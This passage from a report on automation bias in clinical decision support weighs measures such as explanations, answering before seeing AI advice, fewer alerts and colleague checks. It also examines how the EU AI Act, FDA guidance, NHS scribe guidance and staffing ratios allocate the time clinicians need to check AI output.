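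The traffic light is also automated advice, so people can trust it too much. A green light on a wrong recommendation could discourage the clinician from checking it. The planted errors may also have been easier for other models to spot than real errors are. If several models learned the same outdated dose, they would all rate it as correct.

### Explaining the advice

Romeo and Conti reviewed the experiments and concluded that explaining how an AI reached its answer is often not enough to improve decisions or reduce automation bias, even though explanations should in theory help people see when the AI is wrong. They also concluded that explanations may make a system more acceptable.

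In one of those experiments, radiologists saw heat maps marking the parts of a mammogram that had influenced the AI. The maps improved accuracy only when the AI was right and tended to encourage overdiagnosis when it was wrong, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the marked areas and neglected the rest. In other research, complex explanations added to people's cognitive load, while people given very simple ones were the worst at detecting wrong advice. Offering several formats did not solve the problem.

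Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, tested explanations with 23 clinical staff, who had to decide whether to admit patients with cancer and COVID-19. They judged five cases with only the software's score and recommendation, then five others with a chart of the factors behind the score. The researchers found some reduction in automation bias and thought explanations could help with uncertain cases. But for a sizeable share of participants, explanations increased over-reliance or made the software more work to use.

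Each set of five cases included only one in which the software wrongly recommended sending the patient home, and these two cases involved different patients, so the experiment is a weak test of whether explanations help people reject bad advice. It does suggest that clinicians want to know how certain the software is. Of the 23 clinicians, 22 considered this important, slightly more than wanted an explanation.

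Language models can give reasons in ordinary sentences, which may be more useful than a chart. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compared formats in radiology and found that explaining the reasoning behind a diagnosis helped physicians identify and correct the model's errors. A doctor can check a stated reason against the scan, whereas a heat map shows only where to look. However, a fluent argument can also make a wrong diagnosis more convincing, which NEJM Clinician calls the "fluency trap".

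Reading the explanations also takes time. If each takes 30 seconds, 20 recommendations a day add ten minutes, and comparing the reasons with the patient's record takes longer. Romeo and Conti want explanations that encourage users to verify the advice independently. Such explanations would probably be more effective but take more time.

### Committing to an answer first

Cognitive forcing software makes people think before they can accept its advice. It might make them wait for the advice, ask for it, or give their own answer first. Romeo and Conti describe a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues that compared these three designs with simple explanations. When the AI was right, people did about equally well either way. When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing significantly reduced over-reliance.

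Participants liked and trusted the forcing designs less because they found them more demanding. Hospitals that choose software based on staff preference may therefore reject the safer version.

Whether people see the AI's advice before or after forming their own judgement seems to matter a good deal. In a 2024 experiment by Agudo and colleagues, people who saw the AI's judgement first were significantly more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. But Cabitza and colleagues found in 2023 that showing doctors the AI's advice first improved their diagnostic accuracy, even though it increased the influence of wrong advice. Some doctors who answered first clung to their own diagnosis, and others became too trusting after the AI had agreed with them.

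Answering first also takes away much of the time AI might save. If the Indian eye surgeons had to write their own answer before seeing the AI's draft, they would take longer than they would without AI. Cognitive forcing therefore makes most sense for a few high-risk decisions, such as whether to start a dangerous drug, and very little sense for routine messages.

Time pressure can also weaken the benefit. In experiments by Cao and colleagues, people formed a view before seeing the AI's suggestion, and the researchers varied how much time people had before and after it appeared. The suggestion influenced people more when they had less time for the final decision, and they were more likely to trust their own judgement when they had longer to study the problem beforehand. The effect depended on the task, and people resisted the AI's suggestions more in spatial reasoning. Another study in the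 review also found that extra time helps people move away from an AI's initial suggestion.

### Fewer and better alerts

Unlike the other measures, removing useless alerts reduces work directly. If a nurse receives 24 alerts per shift and each takes a minute, removing half saves 12 minutes. The nurse does not have to explain anything to an assistant or follow up afterward. Fewer false alarms could also make the remaining alerts more credible, which would help reduce alert fatigue.

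Reducing false alerts could either lessen automation bias or make it worse. A nurse with 12 alerts has more time to verify each one, but may trust them more because they are usually right. If the software rarely raises a false alarm, the nurse may also take the lack of an alarm as proof that the patient is well.

Correct alerts prevented most omission errors in the prescribing experiment, so removing useful ones would probably do far more harm than the time saved could make up for. A hospital can look for alerts that staff nearly always dismiss, but should have a specialist review the cases before removing any. Staff may be dismissing an alert because it is wrong, or because they are too busy to deal with it.

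### A second person as a check

The crew experiments suggest that having a colleague check automated advice can easily fail to prevent errors. The 144 students in Skitka's study worked as 48 individuals and 48 pairs. In each pair, one student flew and responded to events, while the other helped to watch for problems. The pairs did not miss significantly fewer of the events that the aid failed to announce, or follow significantly fewer of its wrong instructions. On average, individuals and pairs together missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions.

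Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same result in a journal article. In a related NASA experiment, two-person crews of professional pilots also showed automation bias, but the experiment included no pilots working alone for comparison.

The second student in a pair added no measurable protection. If the two had worked independently, they should have done much better. An average of 1.85 misses out of 6 events is a miss rate of about 31%. If each student had a 31% chance of missing an event regardless of what the other did, both would miss it only about 10% of the time, and the pair would overlook about 0.6 of the six events.

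One explanation is social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort when working in a group. Skitka's report cites an experiment in which people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. Another explanation is that the students shared a screen, so a wrong instruction reached both at the same moment and could mislead both.

The second student was also busy. To imitate a co-pilot's other duties, the researchers gave this student 75 multiplication problems with two-digit numbers. The experiment therefore shows that a distracted colleague may be of little help, but it did not test a colleague who had no other task. It could also have missed a modest benefit.

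On a ward, the colleague who checks a dose usually has patients too. If that colleague glances at the same screen and agrees, they have mostly repeated the first nurse's check. The check is better if they start with another source, such as the original order or the patient, and reach an answer before seeing the software's recommendation.

An independent check by a colleague takes longer than a glance. If each check takes two minutes and the ward does 30 per shift, colleagues spend a total of one hour on them. This extra work could make them worse at monitoring the automation used for their own patients, so a hospital would do better to reserve independent checks for the decisions with the most serious consequences.

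### Why more checking needs more time

The table compares the measures by their effect and by what they ask of clinicians.

| Measure | Effect on over-reliance | Cost to a busy clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Training with visible failures | Fewer errors, mainly of the kind shown | Training time, and often more checking afterward |
| Warnings and AI courses | Modest or none | From a minute to several days, once |
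| Accountability | Inconsistent | Little, unless it leads to more checking |
| Explanations | Mixed, and sometimes harmful | Reading time for each recommendation |
| Traffic-light cues | Better diagnostic reasoning in one trial | Seconds, plus the checks they prompt |
| Answering before seeing the advice | Less reliance on wrong advice | A full decision without help each time |
| Fewer alerts | Depends on which alerts go | Saves time |
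| A colleague watching the same screen | None found | The colleague's time |

Most of the measures give people a reason to check the software's advice but no time to do it. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) point out that organisations tend to respond to over-reliance with training or new procedures, which do not address all of its causes. A nurse who knows how the software fails may still accept its advice when three patients need attention at once.

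Delegation has the opposite weakness, because it gives clinicians time but, as the prescribing experiment suggests, no reason to spend it on checking. One way to account for both time and motivation is to assume that clinicians make as many checks as they have time for or as many as they want to make, whichever is fewer.

Suppose again that a nurse receives 20 pieces of advice per shift, one of which is wrong, and that a check finds 54% of errors. The nurse has time for five checks but wants to make only three. Training would make the nurse want to check everything, and delegation would free enough time to do so.

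| Change | Checks per shift | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | One in 12 shifts |
| Delegation only | 3 | One in 12 shifts |
| Training only | 5 | One in 7 shifts |
| Both | 20 | About one in 2 shifts |

These invented figures exaggerate the contrast. A nurse with more time would probably want to check a little more even without training, and no course would persuade everyone to check everything. But the reasoning explains how each measure could look disappointing in a trial of its own and still be worth having. It also suggests that a hospital should find out whether its staff lack time or a reason to check before it spends money on freeing up time or on training.

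Cao and colleagues came closest to testing such a combination, because they varied how much time people had within a cognitive forcing design. But everyone formed a view first, so the experiments could not show whether extra time helps more with cognitive forcing than without it. The experiments also did not vary how much other work people had. Skitka combined training, prompts and a second person, but gave every co-pilot the same sums to do. Kupfer and colleagues combined warnings with different displays and did not vary workload.

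A direct test would compare four groups of shifts: one with extra support staff, one with failure training, one with both and one with neither. If the other measures depend on reducing workload, training should prevent more errors on shifts with support staff than on shifts without them. Assuming the same error rates as in the earlier calculations, the trial would need about 4,400 decisions in each group to detect a difference of two percentage points between the effects of training with and without support staff. That is twice as many per group as a simple comparison of two workloads would need.

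## Who has to make sure that staff have time to check?

Neither the EU's AI Act nor the main US guidance on clinical decision support requires hospitals to give staff a set amount of time to check automated advice. Both rely on clinicians to catch mistakes, but clinicians seldom decide how many patients they have or how many alerts they receive. Hospitals decide most of that, so they should bear most of the responsibility for workload. Manufacturers share some responsibility because the design of their software affects how long a check takes.

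### What each party controls

A nurse can choose which alert to look at first, warn a manager that the ward is too busy, and question advice that looks wrong, but only the hospital can add staff, limit admissions or switch off useless alerts. A regulator can keep a product off the market or set conditions for its use, but it usually has little control over the ward that uses it.

The nurse in the earlier example received 20 pieces of advice per shift and needed 40 minutes to check them all. For four such nurses on a ward, checking takes 2 hours 40 minutes in total, more than a fifth of one nurse's 12-hour shift. If a hospital tells nurses to check everything but adds no staff and removes no work, it has in effect decided that they will skip some checks or some other care.

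Clinicians still need to take some responsibility, because a hospital that gives them time to check cannot make them use it. In the prescribing experiment, many of the medical students did not open the drug reference in some scenarios, although they had no time limit. But reminding people of their responsibility has had inconsistent effects, so it is a poor substitute for giving them time to check.

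### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act divides responsibility between the provider of a high-risk system, usually its manufacturer, and the deployer, such as a hospital that uses it. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system.

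They must also be able "to remain aware" of automation bias, but awareness does not always prevent it. Warnings have reduced automation bias only somewhat in experiments, and doctors have shown it even after 20 hours of training on AI. A nurse who knows about automation bias may still have no time to look up a dose.

The right to override the system also depends on working conditions, and it is less useful to clinicians whose hospital makes them justify each rejection.

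Article 14 does specify how many people must check a system's output in one case. When certain systems identify people remotely from features such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. There is no such rule for medical advice. Lawmakers can therefore write staffing into a safety rule, but having people check separately matters as much as the number of people. In Skitka's experiment, pairs of students who watched the same screen did no better than students working alone.

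The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out hospitals' own duties as deployers. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". The article does not define support or mention staff numbers, workload or time.

A lawyer could reasonably argue that a nurse with no time to check lacks the necessary support. But the same article leaves the hospital free to organise its own resources when it carries out the oversight measures that the provider has specified. The hospital could answer that it chose to meet its duty through training or a telephone helpline. This freedom makes it hard to argue that the Act requires any particular number of nurses, though it does not excuse a hospital whose oversight fails.

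The instructions for use are a more direct way to secure time for checking. In them, the provider (the manufacturer) can specify oversight measures that the deployer (the hospital) must carry out. If a manufacturer specified that a nurse should compare each recommended dose with the original order, the hospital would have to make that possible. The manufacturer is well placed to specify such checks because it can measure how long they take. However, it has a commercial reason to require little checking, since software that needs 40 minutes of checking per shift is harder to sell than software that seems to need none.

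Other duties in Article 26 could reveal a workload problem. Deployers must monitor how the system works and suspend its use if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may pose certain risks. They must also keep any logs they control for at least six months. If those logs record when staff open and accept recommendations, a hospital could look for ones that staff accept within a second or two on busy shifts. Employers must inform workers' representatives and affected staff before using a high-risk system at work, which gives unions a chance to ask who will do the checking. The duty is only to inform, so it does not give workers or their representatives a say over staffing.

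### When the EU rules will apply

Hospitals do not yet have to follow either article. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives two dates:

| Kind of high-risk system | Date the rules apply |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and screening job applicants | 2 December 2027 |
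| AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The later date therefore applies to AI that is high-risk because it is a medical device or a safety component of one. It is a year after the original deadline, according to a table from the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

Manufacturers had hoped for more than a delay. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), the industry association MedTech Europe complained that some industrial AI was exempt while medical devices were not. It wanted manufacturers to meet the AI requirements through existing medical device law instead of following two sets of rules. This dispute is about companies' paperwork, and neither outcome would determine how many nurses a ward needs.

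### How the FDA treats urgent decisions

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Since 2016, American law has excluded decision-support software from the definition of a device if it meets four criteria. The first two concern the kind of data the software uses. Criterion 3 requires the software to support a health professional's decision with recommendations. Criterion 4 requires it to let the professional independently review the basis for those recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software.

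The FDA does not need to review the software as a device because a medical professional is supposed to be able to judge each recommendation. If that professional has no time to do so, neither FDA review nor professional judgment protects patients from a wrong recommendation.

Under the FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software intended for a critical, time-sensitive task does not meet Criterion 4, because the user is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis for its advice. In the webinar *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, Faruq and Deoras (2026) said, for example, that software that raises an alarm for sepsis or stroke remains a device.

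The FDA issued this version on 29 January 2026, replacing one from earlier that month. It is more permissive than the version that the FDA (2022) had published in September 2022:

| Issue | 2022 text | Version in force |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent decisions | Fail Criteria 3 and 4 | Fail Criterion 4 |
| A single recommendation | Fails Criterion 3 | Still fails Criterion 3, but the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
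| Why single recommendations are a concern | People are more likely to accept a single answer without considering other information | The passage on automation bias no longer includes this explanation |
| Explaining the advice | Describe the data, methods and test results in plain language | Similar, but avoid information overload and put the most relevant information first |

The change for urgent decisions is smaller than it looks. *Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* (Fulmer and Paulsen, 2022) listed time-critical alarms among the outputs that failed Criterion 3. Software has to meet all four criteria to avoid regulation as a device, so an urgent alarm that fails only Criterion 4 is still regulated.

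The change for single recommendations matters more. Under the 2022 text, a score for a patient's risk of a particular disease failed Criterion 3. The FDA now does not intend to enforce device rules for software that predicts future heart problems from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. It still regulates similar software that predicts a heart problem within the next 24 hours, because someone has to act on that prediction sooner.

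A good argument for the new approach is that if only one antibiotic is suitable, adding two unsuitable ones to the screen gives the doctor more to read without making the advice safer. But more software that offers a single answer can now reach clinicians without prior FDA review, which makes the clinician's own check more important.

The guidance also treats a lack of time as a result of the decision's urgency, but it can just as easily result from a doctor's workload. In one of its examples, software ranks cancer drugs for a patient and gives the doctor the full reports of the studies behind the ranking. The FDA assumes that the doctor has "sufficient time and training" to assess them. Choosing a cancer drug may not be urgent, but an oncologist with 15 minutes per patient could struggle to assess even one study during the appointment. The manufacturer can describe its intended user as someone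 with enough time, but nothing in the example requires a hospital to give its doctors that time.

Usability tests could narrow this gap. The FDA notes that developers may sometimes need them to show that their software meets Criterion 4. The tests would come closer to showing whether doctors will check the advice at work if they included a realistic list of patients and a ringing phone, because a test in a quiet room would show only that doctors can check it.

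The FDA also states that automation bias increases when people must act urgently, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. It cites only a 2004 aeronautics conference paper. In the pathology experiment, a countdown made experts rely slightly more on the AI but did not make them abandon correct answers more often. The FDA's caution is still reasonable, because people without enough time cannot review the basis for a recommendation, whether or not time pressure also makes them more trusting.

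### Guidance on AI scribes in England

NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, last edited in May 2026, makes the person who uses an AI scribe responsible for the accuracy of what goes into the patient's record. They must check the scribe's notes every time, "within a timeframe that allows for a meaningful review", and correct any mistakes before the notes enter the record. If the scribe has translated a conversation, someone who understands the language may need to check the translation too.

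The phrase about timing is useful because doctors' memories of a visit soon fade. But the guidance makes the clinician responsible for this and does not tell anyone to lengthen appointments or set aside time for it. Careful review could also use up the time a scribe saves.

NHS England's separate advice for organisations, *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, gives employers a larger role. They should ensure that users review and approve the output before anyone acts on it, train staff to keep doing so, and audit the notes. They should also collect and analyse data on the scribe's performance independently of the manufacturer. NHS organisations may still be liable for claims arising from AI products, though clear contracts with suppliers can reduce the financial risk.

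Liability gives a hospital a financial reason to care whether notes are accurate. The hospital could respond by giving doctors more time to check notes, or by making them tick a box to confirm that they have read each one. The box is cheaper and may help the hospital blame the doctor later, but it does not make the review more careful. An audit using test notes with planted errors would show better than ticked boxes whether staff have enough time.

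### What staffing ratios can and cannot do

A nurse staffing ratio limits how many patients each nurse can have. California, for example, requires at least one nurse for every two patients in intensive care. Ratios are the most direct legal limit on workload and, unlike rules about software, could protect time for checking. If a clerk or an AI system saves a nurse an hour, the hospital can't use that hour to give the nurse more patients than the ratio allows. If the ratio counts only registered nurses, the hospital also can't meet it by replacing them with assistants, the change most strongly linked to more deaths.

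However, a ratio is based on the number of patients and doesn't account for automated advice. Suppose a nurse has two patients and the hospital introduces software that produces 12 alerts per patient per shift, each of which takes a minute to check. The nurse has 24 more minutes of work per shift, and the hospital still complies with the ratio. It would also comply if it dismissed the assistants and clerks whose help gave the nurse time to check.

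A hospital could correct for this by adding the expected checking time to its staffing calculations before it buys software. It could get a first estimate by multiplying the number of recommendations per shift by the minutes each check takes. A legal limit based on alerts would be harder to write, because one alert may take five seconds to check and another ten minutes, and hospitals might suppress useful alerts to stay under the limit.

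### Does AI justify thinner staffing?

Nurses' unions and some researchers argue that hospitals use AI to justify employing fewer people. They say managers cut posts based on the time software is supposed to save, leaving the remaining staff to check its output as well as look after patients. Hospital managers reply that they cannot hire enough staff, so automation is the only relief available. Without the software, they argue, the posts would often still be empty and nurses would have less help.

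Both accounts can be true of different hospitals. Far fewer clinicians at the University of Wisconsin's health system had virtual scribes once AI scribes spread, so software does sometimes replace people. But scribes do clerical work, so this example does not show that hospitals are replacing nurses. Modi's argument that decision support often adds tasks without removing any strengthens the unions' case, because a hospital that cuts posts expecting savings may find that the work has grown.

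The managers' strongest evidence is the Swedish breast screening trial, in which AI cut radiologists' workload without worsening results. Refusing such a system would not give a hospital more radiologists. But in the trial, most cases needed one fewer reading by a radiologist, which is different from asking the same number of nurses to supervise more software.

Much of the dispute is about who gets the saved time. The British government has promoted AI scribes partly because they could let clinicians focus on the patient during appointments, and partly because they could help emergency departments see more people. Both aims are worthwhile, but any saved time that a hospital uses to see more people is no longer available for giving each patient more attention.

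A hospital could help settle the argument by publishing its staffing levels, vacancies and alerts per nurse before and after it introduces a system. If it cuts posts that it could have filled, the unions' complaint is justified there. If it has advertised the posts for a year without success, the managers have a good case for using the software. They would still have to decide what the existing staff can stop doing, because a hospital with too few nurses also has too few people to check the software.
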